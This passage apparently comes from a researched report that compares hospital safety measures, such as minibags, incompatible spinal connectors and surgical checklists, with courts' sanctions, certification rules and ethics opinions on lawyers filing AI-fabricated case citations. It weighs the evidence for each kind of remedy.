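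| 1991 | The FDA improves US labeling requirements | A new US case in 1995 |
| 1998 | A US safety institute issues an alert | Another alert in 2000, after four more incidents in four countries |
| 2000 | The institute and the FDA promise greater efforts | US deaths reported in 2003 and 2005 |
| 2001 | Britain issues national protocols | By 2004 only half of hospitals comply |

The British protocols followed the death of Wayne Jowett, an 18-year-old patient in Nottingham. His case received the kind of investigation that *Mata* did not. According to Patient Safety Learning's *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre*, an outside accident investigator found more than 40 weaknesses in the hospital's system, and the inquiry recommended separate prescription charts, better training, clearer labels and a spinal needle with a different connection. The supervising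 doctor still faced a manslaughter charge.

Three years after the protocols came out, every hospital reported following them, but an independent review found that only 50% were. In 2010, Noble and Donaldson described Jowett as the last British patient to die this way, so the protocols may have helped despite the poor compliance.

It is hard to tell from case counts which responses changed routines, because this cancer-medication accident is so rare. In the US, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which issued the 1998 alert, had received voluntary reports of six cases in 30 years, according to California Healthline's *JCAHO Issues Warning on Cancer Medication*. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported in 1994 that better labels had eliminated the error in the US since 1991, but another American case occurred a year later. At an average of one case every five years, a three-year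 gap would happen by chance about 55% of the time (e^−0.6). A gap would have to last about 15 years for that probability to fall to 5% (e^−3). Hospitals probably also leave some cases unreported for fear of lawsuits, so a period without reports is even weaker evidence that the error has stopped.

### Small bags and incompatible connectors

A hospital can make it much harder to inject vincristine into the spine by mistake by diluting the drug in a small bag of fluid, called a minibag, instead of supplying it in a syringe. The bag holds too much to inject into the spine and is hard to attach to a spinal needle. ISMP has recommended minibags since 2001. It knows of more than 140 deaths after vincristine was injected into the spine from a syringe, and has received no report of a wrong-route error with a minibag. Many of those deaths date from years when few hospitals used minibags, so these counts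 are weaker evidence for minibags than the physical obstacle is.

American hospitals took about 20 years to adopt this fairly simple remedy. A quarter of the respondents to an ISMP survey used minibags in December 2005, and only about half did by 2016 (Healio, 2016). By 2021, 94% of hospitals said they fully complied, according to *Eliminating vincristine administration events* (2017, updated 2023), an advisory from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. These surveys are self-reported, as the misleading British reports were. Between the first and last surveys, professional bodies changed their standards, cancer centers ran a campaign, and in 2020 the FDA removed the syringe instructions from the drug's official labeling.

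Hospitals abroad were slower to stop using syringes. In a 2015 survey covering 42 countries, 31.1% of centers still used them at least sometimes. The reasons pharmacists mostly cited were the shorter infusion time and fear that the drug would leak out of the vein, although such leaks proved very rare.

A different connector is a stronger safeguard than a minibag because it is a forcing function, a design feature that prevents a task from going forward until someone has taken a safe step. An ordinary syringe will not attach to spinal equipment that has the NRFit connector, which is now used in Britain. A legal equivalent would be court software that refused a brief until its citations matched real cases.

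Engineers had the idea long before hospitals could use it. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a prototype that a hospital in Adelaide was developing in 2002. The international standard dates from 2010, but gaps in the range of devices and an unreliable supply delayed the change, according to NHSScotland Assure's *National Patient Safety Alert* (2024). Noble and Donaldson add that manufacturers saw little demand for a new product.

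*Transition to NRFit™ connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures* (NHS England, January 2024) gave English hospitals a year to switch connectors and warned that regulators could act against those that didn't. The deadline fell 24 years after the accident in Nottingham, and NHS England was still issuing guidance then for procedures that lacked compatible devices. The delay was not inevitable, since Japan reportedly changed its syringe connectors in under a year after a patient died.

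Connectors can't stop every wrong injection into the spine. In 2007 a Chinese factory contaminated two drugs meant for spinal use with vincristine, and 193 patients are believed to have received it. Fox News' *Nashville hospital medication error leaves at least 1 patient paralyzed* (2026) reported in August that four joint-replacement patients in Tennessee had received potassium phosphate in the spine instead of an anesthetic. State investigators found pharmacy errors and several systemic failures, according to *State investigation into drug mix-up at Nashville hospital pharmacy* (Kraus, 2026). If a pharmacy supplies the wrong drug as the anesthetic, a doctor can put it in the correct spinal syringe, and the connector will fit.

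The Nashville hospital then announced new safeguards. *Nashville hospital adds pharmacy safeguards after drug mix-up* (Kraus, 2026) reports that some experts already considered them industry standards. The hospital could have learned from other hospitals' accidents, but it seems to have acted only after its own.

### Taking potassium off the wards

Injecting concentrated potassium chloride without diluting it can stop a patient's heart. Most potassium overdoses are hospital accidents involving concentrated injections, according to *Detection of Fatal Potassium Overdose*, which recommends diluted products and strict storage rules. Nurses can't pick up the concentrate by mistake if the hospital keeps it off their ward.

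*Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* describes a large Israeli hospital that used to send the concentrate to every ward in the routine weekly order. Staff kept it in a separate cupboard with a warning sticker, and nurses added the required dose to a bag of fluid. The hospital reconsidered this practice without a death among its own patients to prompt it, while it was seeking international accreditation, which pays particular attention to dangerous drugs.

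Removal doesn't eliminate potassium from the hospital, because patients still need it. If the pharmacy dilutes it, one mistake there could reach several patients. Intensive care units also use a lot of potassium. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards* (Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen, 2026) examines 11 years of incident reports from Finnish units.

The case for removal, like the case for minibags, rests mostly on how it makes the error physically harder to make. Fatal mix-ups are too rare for one hospital to measure a change in their rate, and a fall in national reports could mean either fewer accidents or less reporting.

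### The surgical checklist

Deaths after surgery are common enough for a study to measure changes in their rate. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, tested a 19-item WHO checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams used it to confirm the patient and the procedure, identify everyone in the room and check that they had considered several safety steps. The rate of deaths in the hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

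This good news spread much faster than the vincristine warnings had. Britain's health service began a national program within weeks. Ontario's government decided to publish how often each hospital used a checklist, and every hospital in a later study had adopted one by September 2010.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before they adopted checklists with about 106,000 afterward. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that was not statistically significant, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. These results are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but they don't rule out a smaller one. If the drop of 0.06 percentage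 points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

The two sides debated this result in Urbach, Dimick and colleagues' *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Haynes and Gawande, who helped develop the checklist, objected that Urbach's team had studied hospitals too soon after they adopted it and had included many minor outpatient operations, which rarely kill anyone. But the team had also analyzed inpatients separately and found a similar, nonsignificant fall in the death rate, from 1.71% to 1.58%. Using longer or shorter study periods did not change the findings much.

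Their other, stronger objection is that Ontario required no team training and hospitals measured their own compliance. The hospitals reported compliance of 98% or more after June 2010, but a nurse can tick every box on the form even if nobody in the room has stopped to listen. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At one Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it for only 39% of operations.

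Haynes and Gawande cited two programs that gave hospitals more support.

| Where | How hospitals adopted the checklist | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | A pilot study with researchers watching | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Ontario | Public reporting, with no required team training | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Scotland | Part of a national safety program | 39% lower for inpatient surgery |
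| South Carolina | A voluntary program with coaching and team training | 22% lower at hospitals that finished it, no overall effect statewide |

Urbach and Dimick replied that hospitals that finish a demanding program differ from those that don't, and might have improved without a checklist. The Dutch data have the same problem. Patients whose teams completed the checklist had less than half the odds of dying, but a team rushing a very sick patient into surgery may skip the form. The only randomized trial published at the time covered just two hospitals and found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, also found mixed results.

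The Ontario study is the best evidence on what happens when a government simply tells hospitals to use a checklist, because it covered nearly all hospitals, not just the keen ones. The benefit was small at most. It is still uncertain whether a well-supported checklist saves many lives, because nobody has separated its effect from the effects of training and the hospitals' own motivation.

### Measurement and authority in Michigan

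An earlier project in Michigan shows how much else can accompany a successful checklist. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes an effort to reduce infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors put into large veins. The checklist covered five steps, including washing hands and removing lines that patients no longer needed.

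A doctor and a nurse led the work in each intensive care unit. Staff could stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency, and a cart kept the necessary supplies together. The units also received regular reports of their own infection rates, a kind of feedback that lawyers rarely get.

The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over about a year and a half. These are large improvements, and the units could measure infections directly, but the project had no control group, so infections might have fallen somewhat without it. The project also can't show whether the checklist, the feedback or the nurses' authority mattered most.

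### Ranking the remedies

Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health ranks removing a hazard first, then substituting something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls such as rules and training, and finally protective equipment. Medical versions of this ranking usually put forcing functions at or near the top and training at the bottom.

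| Remedy, strongest first | Medical example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | No concentrated potassium on the ward | The risk moves to the pharmacy |
| Forcing function | A spinal connector that rejects ordinary syringes | The right syringe contains the wrong drug |
| Checklist or standard procedure | The surgical checklist | Staff tick the boxes without doing the checks |
| Rule | Britain's vincristine protocols | Hospitals report compliance that they haven't achieved |
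| Training, warning or reminder | FDA letters, a sticker on a cupboard | People forget it or don't act on it |

Hospitals mostly choose weaker remedies. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 safety measures planned by teams at four British hospitals. Thirty-five were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. The teams had special training and time set aside to look for hazards, so lack of attention doesn't explain the choice. A ward team can rewrite a procedure, but stronger remedies are usually harder to design and introduce, and some, such as redesigning a syringe, are beyond what the team can do.

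There is little evidence for the ranking in medicine, although it makes sense, and Liberati and colleagues argue that it lacks validity there. It puts a lecture and a realistic rehearsal for a whole team in the same category, "training." It also doesn't account for whether a remedy fits the problem or whether managers support it. The Michigan checklist would count as a weak, administrative measure, yet infections fell sharply after the units adopted it along with the other changes.

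Research on accidents at work also leaves open whether engineering controls work better than rules or training. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found strong evidence that engineering controls had a moderate effect over one to three years, but only limited evidence of a small effect after that. It found just two studies of administrative controls, too few to judge them.

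Some studies use the ranking instead of measuring results. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* sorted hospitals' recommendations into strong, medium and weak according to criteria from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. This shows which remedies hospitals choose, but the labels are predictions of how well those remedies will work. To test them, researchers would have to follow the hospitals and count accidents.

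The ranking also leaves out how long each response takes to introduce. A regulator can send every hospital a warning in a day, while the spinal connector took more than two decades to reach England. Until then, patients there depended on protocols that half the hospitals weren't following in 2004.

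## Have sanctions and public embarrassment deterred lawyers?

Courts have responded to fabricated citations mainly by punishing lawyers. A few penalties are now far harsher than the one in *Mata*, though small fines and warnings are still common. Lawyers keep filing invented cases, but this is weaker evidence that the lighter penalties failed than many judges take it to be.

### The cost of checking and the cost of getting caught

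According to deterrence theory, people are less likely to break a rule when the expected penalty outweighs the gain. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. In theory, doubling either one has the same effect, but in practice the chance of getting caught seems to matter more. Criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much stronger evidence for deterrence from the likelihood of getting caught than from longer sentences.

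A lawyer with an AI-drafted brief faces one more uncertainty, because the brief may contain nothing false:

*expected loss = chance of an invented citation × chance that the court finds it × loss if it does*

Suppose a brief has 20 citations and each takes ten minutes to check, for a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes. That costs a solo lawyer $1,000 at $300 an hour, and a large firm $2,000 at $600 an hour. Suppose also that courts catch one in five briefs that contain an invented citation, and that getting caught costs a solo lawyer $10,000 in fines, fees and time, and a large firm $500,000, mostly from lost clients. These figures are all guesses, but the first two percentages in the table come from the false citation rates that Liu and colleagues measured, 6.57% and 1.23%.

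| Chance that the brief contains an invented citation | Solo lawyer's expected loss (checking costs $1,000) | Large firm's expected loss (checking costs $2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 74% (GPT-5.1) | $1,480 | $74,000 |
| 22% (best version of mid-2024) | $440 | $22,000 |
| 2% (the guess of a lawyer who trusts the tool) | $40 | $2,000 |

A full check is worth the solo lawyer's time only with the worse model. If the lawyer believes the chance of an invented citation is 2%, the loss from getting caught would have to reach $250,000 to justify checking. The large firm has good reason to check in the first two cases and breaks even in the third. But the decision may fall to a tired associate, who would bear only part of the firm's loss.

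Few lawyers do this arithmetic, and many check because they owe it to their clients. The example also leaves out a cheaper option, which is to search for each case name just to see whether the case exists. That might take 20 minutes, or $100 of the solo lawyer's time, and even modest fines would justify it with either model. A lawyer who skips this search probably thinks the risk is close to zero or hasn't thought about it, and a larger fine would do little to change that.

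### From $5,000 to $110,000

OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports that the largest known penalty as of June 2026 came from a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Joanne Couvrette had sued her two brothers for $12 million. Her lawyers' briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight fabricated quotations. After the brothers' lawyers pointed out the errors, her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, removed the false material and refiled. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

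Clarke fined Brigandi $15,500 in December 2025. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes the formula he used, which came from an Oregon appeals court and set fines of $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation. Brigandi and the local lawyer also had to pay $94,704 of the brothers' legal fees, bringing the total to about $110,200, according to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026). Clarke also permanently dismissed Couvrette's claims, partly because the evidence suggested she had helped produce the fake citations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

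The headline figure exaggerates how much harsher the punishment has become. The fine was about three times the one in *Mata*, and the other 86% of the total repaid the opposing side's costs. Avianca, the opposing side in *Mata*, had never requested its costs. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opponents have now learned to ask for their fees, and that these requests account for the largest sums.

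Fee awards may deter better than fines of the same size, because they also give opponents a reason to look for invented cases. Some judges are also pushing opponents to check citations. In November 2025 a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the other side's citations, though it did not punish him, the ABA Journal reported. Pfefferkorn, by contrast, emphasizes the size of the penalty. She told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention.

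Other courts have dismissed cases or suspended lawyers. The federal appeals court for the western states suspended two immigration lawyers on June 3, 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. That same week, the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition whose supporting documents cited nonexistent cases, its first sanction of this kind. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

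### *Johnson v. Dunn*

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama made the fullest argument that fines don't work. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025 Dunn's lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm, filed two routine motions with five false citations. Johnson's lawyers reported them to the court within about a week.

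In June 2023, the month of the *Mata* fine, Butler Snow emailed all its lawyers a warning that AI output could look perfectly researched but be completely wrong. They needed written permission to use AI tools for research, and then had to check the results by traditional methods. An AI committee was drafting a fuller policy, and some of the firm's lawyers had published articles about the dangers.

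Matthew Reeves, a partner, knew the policy and ignored it. He used ChatGPT to find cases for two points and added them to drafts by William Cranford, whom he supervised. Cranford checked Reeves's changes for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. He told the court he did not normally check citations his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, never read the first motion. He skimmed the second on a Sunday night and approved it within about 15 minutes, concentrating on the facts and headings. He assumed whoever added a citation had checked it.

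All three apologized, and the firm asked for a modest sanction, arguing that real cases supported the same points and that the publicity had already been significant. Judge Anna Manasco rejected both arguments. She wrote that finding real support afterward was "a stroke of pure luck" and that a lighter sanction for it would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of the law to use AI without checking. She also did not think courts should leave professional discipline to the media.

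Manasco reviewed the fines in earlier cases, most of them between $500 and $5,000, and concluded that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite." The three lawyers had warnings, firm policies and good research databases, and must have known that getting caught would be embarrassing. She also thought lighter sanctions had little effect when a client stood by its lawyer. A representative of Alabama's attorney general had said at the hearing that Lunsford was still the office's "counsel of choice".

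Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but she did not fine anyone. She had her order published in the official series of federal trial court decisions. She also gave the lawyers ten days to send it to every lawyer at their firm, and to the client, the opposing lawyers and the judge in each of their pending cases. This publicity reached people who could act on it. A judge who has just received such an order will probably look up the sender's next citations, which makes any further false ones in those cases more likely to be caught. Another federal order from Alabama, summarized by Ropes & Gray, required a lawyer to file a copy in every case he appears in over the next 12 months.

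Manasco stopped short of suspending the three lawyers because another law firm had checked more than 2,400 of their team's citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. Reeves's lapse was therefore apparently rare and would have been hard to predict from his record. She also released Butler Snow without a sanction because she thought its precautions had been reasonable. Yet Lunsford's account suggests that nobody on his team was required to check a citation that a partner added. The firm promised to review every authority before filing, including those that senior lawyers supply.

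### Caught before, and caught again

In February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi fined Heather Hersh $2,500 over a brief containing 16 fabricated quotations, several of them about when courts may punish lawyers. Her law firm was appealing an order to pay about $33,000 for filing a lawsuit without investigating it properly. Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that Hersh first blamed public versions of the cases and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. The court searched the free databases she named and found none of the quotations.

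Hersh had been in trouble eight months earlier. In June 2025 a Texas magistrate judge found that she had acted recklessly in another case, which Elrod does not link to AI. He chose not to fine her, trusting that she had learned the importance of diligence and candor, and warned that similar conduct would probably cost her money next time. (The appeals court had already cancelled the $33,000 order on other grounds, so her firm came out well ahead despite the fine.)

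*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, provides more direct evidence about repeat offending. A lawyer was suing the city over unpaid fees, and both sides filed briefs that cited invented cases. Judge Sharion Aycock found the false citations herself, and the lawyers learned about their own from her order. Apparently neither side had noticed the other's.

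On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had used AI, and a local lawyer had let the brief be signed without checking it. Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required her to verify AI output, and most of her 2025 training courses had covered AI. Kathleen Wilson, who represented the other side, said she had not known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock didn't believe her.

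On June 8, 2026, Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each and referred them to their state bars. She also barred Williams and Wilson from her court for two years. As far as the order shows, the clients had done nothing wrong, but they lost a March trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers.

In January, Wilson appeared before Aycock at a hearing about invented cases in her own work and apologized. Less than two months later, in March, she filed two documents containing nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her in April. Aycock had not yet imposed the two-year ban when she filed them, so they do not show that such a ban fails to deter. But the hearing, though more vivid than a news story, had not changed how she worked.

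Firms can have repeat problems too. In February 2026, Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* reported a new accusation against Gordon Rees, which had adopted its citation policy after the Alabama bankruptcy case. But this was an accusation rather than a finding, and a firm with a bad record attracts closer scrutiny.

### Penalties still vary widely

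| Date | Case | Lawyers had to pay | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *Mata* | $5,000 | Letters to the client and to judges |
| July 2025 | *Johnson* | Nothing | Three lawyers removed and referred to the bar |
| December 2025 and March 2026 | *Couvrette* | About $110,200 | Claims permanently dismissed |
| January 2026 | A Pennsylvania federal case | $4,000 | A second lawyer had to share his firm's AI policy |
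| February 2026 | *Fletcher* | $2,500 | None |
| May 2026 | A Maine federal case | Nothing | A training course and new office procedures |
| June 2026 | *Withers* | $8,000 in total | Four lawyers removed, two of them barred for two years |

The Pennsylvania case involved at least eight false citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). The Maine penalty comes from Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). In these cases, the largest penalties have risen much more than the smallest, though the cases are not a representative sample. The $2,500 fines in *Fletcher* and *Leiske* were half of what Castel imposed in 2023. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes responses ranging from warnings to penalties of tens of thousands of dollars.

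Some of this variation is deliberate, because judges are more lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes. In Oregon's federal court, a month before Clarke fined Brigandi, another judge imposed no sanction on Buchalter or its co-counsel for citing two invented cases. The lawyers had admitted the problem promptly, and Law360's *Buchalter Won't Be Sanctioned For 'Hallucinated' AI Citations* quotes the judge as satisfied with their remedies. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline penalty, while candor, delay and concealment often shape the final one.

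Variation in penalties also makes the threat vague. A lawyer who hears about both Buchalter and Brigandi could reasonably expect anything from no penalty to a ruinous one, and people who are confident in their own work tend to expect the milder outcome.

### Would harsher penalties make lawyers hide their mistakes?

Suppose a lawyer discovers an invented case in a brief already on file. Confessing will cost $2,000, and hiding it will cost $10,000 if the court finds out, which the lawyer thinks has a 15% chance of happening. Hiding it has an expected cost of $1,500, so the lawyer keeps quiet. Doubling both penalties doesn't change the decision, because confessing would then cost $4,000 and hiding an expected $3,000. Tripling only the original penalty for concealment would raise its expected cost to $4,500, making it cheaper to confess for $2,000.

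Harsher penalties need not encourage concealment if courts show enough leniency to lawyers who admit their mistakes rather than hide them. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been forthcoming. *Johnson* gives lawyers less reason to confess. The Butler Snow lawyers admitted everything on the first working day after Manasco demanded an explanation, but they were still removed from the case and had to send the order to their other clients. Their honesty seems to have helped them avoid suspension, but a lawyer deciding whether to confess might not notice that.

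Lawyers were already hiding mistakes when the usual fine was a few thousand dollars, as Schwartz did in 2023, so harsh penalties are not the only cause of concealment. No one knows whether concealment has become more common since then, because lawyers who succeed at it never appear in the record.

### Do continued filings prove that deterrence failed?

Elrod noted that the problem had grown despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges, and counted 239 US cases involving lawyers by February 2026. Kaste similarly pointed to the $3,000 fines for two lawyers who represented MyPillow's chief executive, which were widely reported but seem to have had little effect. Charlotin told him of a day with ten new cases, each from a different court. Even so, judges often argue that sanctions and public embarrassment deter lawyers.

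But the number of cases can rise as AI use grows even when sanctions work, and that number excludes the invented citations that lawyers removed because they feared a fine. Neither Manasco nor Elrod cited a study of whether sanctions change what lawyers file.

The count would also be slow to show any deterrent effect. The lawyers in *Withers* filed their briefs before Clarke's first order in *Couvrette*, yet their case counts toward the 2026 total. Even if the $110,000 penalty had led every lawyer to check their filings, judges would still have spent months punishing lawyers for earlier ones.

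Few of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared more than once. This is consistent with sanctions deterring the lawyers who receive them, although many had had only a few months to reoffend.

The argument against small fines is therefore plausible but unproven. The threat of sanctions did fail to deter some lawyers who had good reason to take it seriously, such as Reeves and Williams. Both knew that AI invents cases and worked under a rule requiring them to check its output. A harsher penalty might have stopped them, but only if they had thought, when they filed, that one of their own citations might be false.

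## Have court rules, certificates and training changed what lawyers do?

Publicity about *Mata* has clearly changed the written rules. Judges have issued hundreds of orders and rulings about AI, the American Bar Association (ABA) has published an ethics opinion, and Florida and California have adopted statewide requirements. It is much less clear whether lawyers check more citations as a result, because nobody seems to have compared filings in courts with and without such rules.

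### A certificate for every lawyer

Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas issued the first well-known order on AI use on May 30, 2023, about three weeks before Castel's ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reproduces it. Every lawyer before Starr had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI's language in printed law reports or traditional legal databases. Starr said he would strike the filings of lawyers who did not submit a certificate. He objected that AI programs make up quotations and citations and have sworn no oath to uphold the law.

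In the court's template, *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, the lawyer certifies either that AI will not draft "any filing in this case" or that a person will check what it drafts. A lawyer can sign this months before writing a brief, so it works more as a warning than as a check.

The declaration has one advantage over a news story as a warning, because every lawyer in the case has to sign it. Pfefferkorn thinks lawyers may not take in the risk until every court requires such a declaration and every state bar requires training on AI research tools. Even then, she expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the problem and cite invented cases anyway.

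Other judges soon wrote their own versions. On June 8, 2023, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes of northern Illinois told parties to disclose which AI tool they had used and how, according to Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023). He also said he would treat an ordinary Rule 11 signature as a statement that the signer had read every cited authority.

### The rule the Fifth Circuit dropped

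In late 2023 the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a similar certificate from everyone who filed a document there. Filers would have certified that they had not used generative AI, or that a human had reviewed and approved all the text it generated, "including all citations and legal analysis" (proposed rule, quoted in King & Spalding, *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use*, 2024).

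More than a dozen lawyers and a federal judge in Texas objected to the Fifth Circuit's proposed AI rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). They feared it would discourage lawyers from using AI in helpful ways. An article in The Texas Lawbook argued that the rule largely repeated existing ones and might lead to side disputes about the certificate instead of the case.

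The court dropped its proposed certificate requirement in June 2024. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, it reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse. It later acted on that warning by fining Heather Hersh, whose brief in *Fletcher* contained fabricated quotations. A certificate would have required Hersh to state whether she had used AI, but it would have kept the quotations out of her brief only if signing it had prompted her to look them up.

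### The ABA's Formal Opinion 512

The ABA published Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It applies existing ethics rules, including the duties of competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty toward courts, to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because the states make and enforce the binding rules. The ABA told lawyers to review AI output, including citations, before giving it to a court, and managers to set clear policies.

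For other work, the ABA said the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has good reason from experience to rely on a tool may need to check less. That is sensible for many tasks, but the research on automation bias suggests that good experience with a tool also makes people careless. The opinion did not stop the filings. Pfefferkorn pointed out in October 2025 that Charlotin had added dozens of cases since its publication.

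### The rules of 2026

Several courts and one legislature went further in 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, court rule 2.515 | In force since June 15 | Whoever signs a filing represents that its authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| Connecticut, state courts | Issued in June | Filers independently verify citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced |
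| Texas, Rule 13 | Proposed in June | The signer has verified that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
| California, SB 574 | Signed on September 30 | A responsible lawyer personally reads and verifies each citation, and lawyers disclose AI use |
| California State Bar, ethics rules | Proposed, with comments closed on August 6 | Lawyers verify authorities, and managers make reasonable efforts to set AI policies |
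| Tenth Circuit | Adopted in November, with penalties from January 2027 | Filers certify that a person verified all authorities and quotations |

The Supreme Court of Florida amended its rule in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Signers already represented that a filing had good grounds "to the best of" their knowledge. The amendment added a statement about authorities without that qualification. A lawyer who relied on a paralegal's check would therefore still have made a false representation if a cited case did not exist, although the judge could decide not to punish it.

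The court also barred Florida's lower courts from requiring their own AI disclosures or certificates. Several judicial circuits had adopted such requirements, and the court called them reasonable but thought they had created a patchwork of rules. The ordinary signature now serves the same purpose as the local certificates did.

The Supreme Court of Texas proposed a similar rule in *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026). The Texas rule also mentions holdings, meaning what a court decided, so it is clearer than Florida's phrase "accurately cited" in covering real cases cited for something they did not decide. According to a note, the rule is not for disputes about how to interpret a real case. Before dismissing a case, judges would have to try milder sanctions or explain why those would not be enough. The court expected the rule to take effect on October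 1, but Demir still described it as a proposal that month.

Connecticut's judges require filers to verify AI output and have threatened those who don't with sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

California's legislature passed SB 574 with no votes against it. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* reports that the bill bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to AI and requires them to take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material. Lawyers must also disclose when they used generative AI to produce a court document, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) lists the bill as Chapter 858 of the year's statutes. California laws normally take effect on the following January 1, so lawyers have probably not had to comply yet.

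The bill's drafting history shows how hard it is to assign responsibility for reading the cited cases. An earlier version barred any citation that "the" attorney responsible for a filing had not personally read and verified. Legislators changed "the" attorney to "an" attorney, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). The change lets a team divide the reading, which is practical for a long brief, but each lawyer may then assume that another has read the case, as may have happened in *Lexos*.

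Legislators were less strict with judges than with lawyers. The bill originally required judges to disclose whether they or their staff had relied on AI for a ruling. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), legislators agreed to instead require the state's Judicial Council to review its guidance on judges' use of AI every two years.

The State Bar of California has separately proposed adding explanatory comments to existing ethics rules. The state's supreme court asked for the proposals in August 2025, according to the bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Indisputably's *California’s Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* argues that the proposals create no new duties.

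The Tenth Circuit is the first federal appeals court to adopt a special rule on AI hallucinations. The rule lets judges refuse to consider the issue that a bad citation was meant to support, strike the document or dismiss the appeal (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The Fifth Circuit's critics had said existing duties were enough. Chris Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, told Reuters in September that lawyers already had to check their filings, but the court kept seeing cases in which they had not.

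### Disclosing that AI was used

The Northern District of Texas, in *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), adopted a district-wide disclosure rule in the same week that the Fifth Circuit dropped its proposal. Anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, and filing a brief without the disclosure certifies that AI prepared no part of it. The rule doesn't require anyone to look up the cases that a brief cites. It also covers only briefs, so a judge found that a man representing himself could not have broken it by using AI for a complaint, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024).

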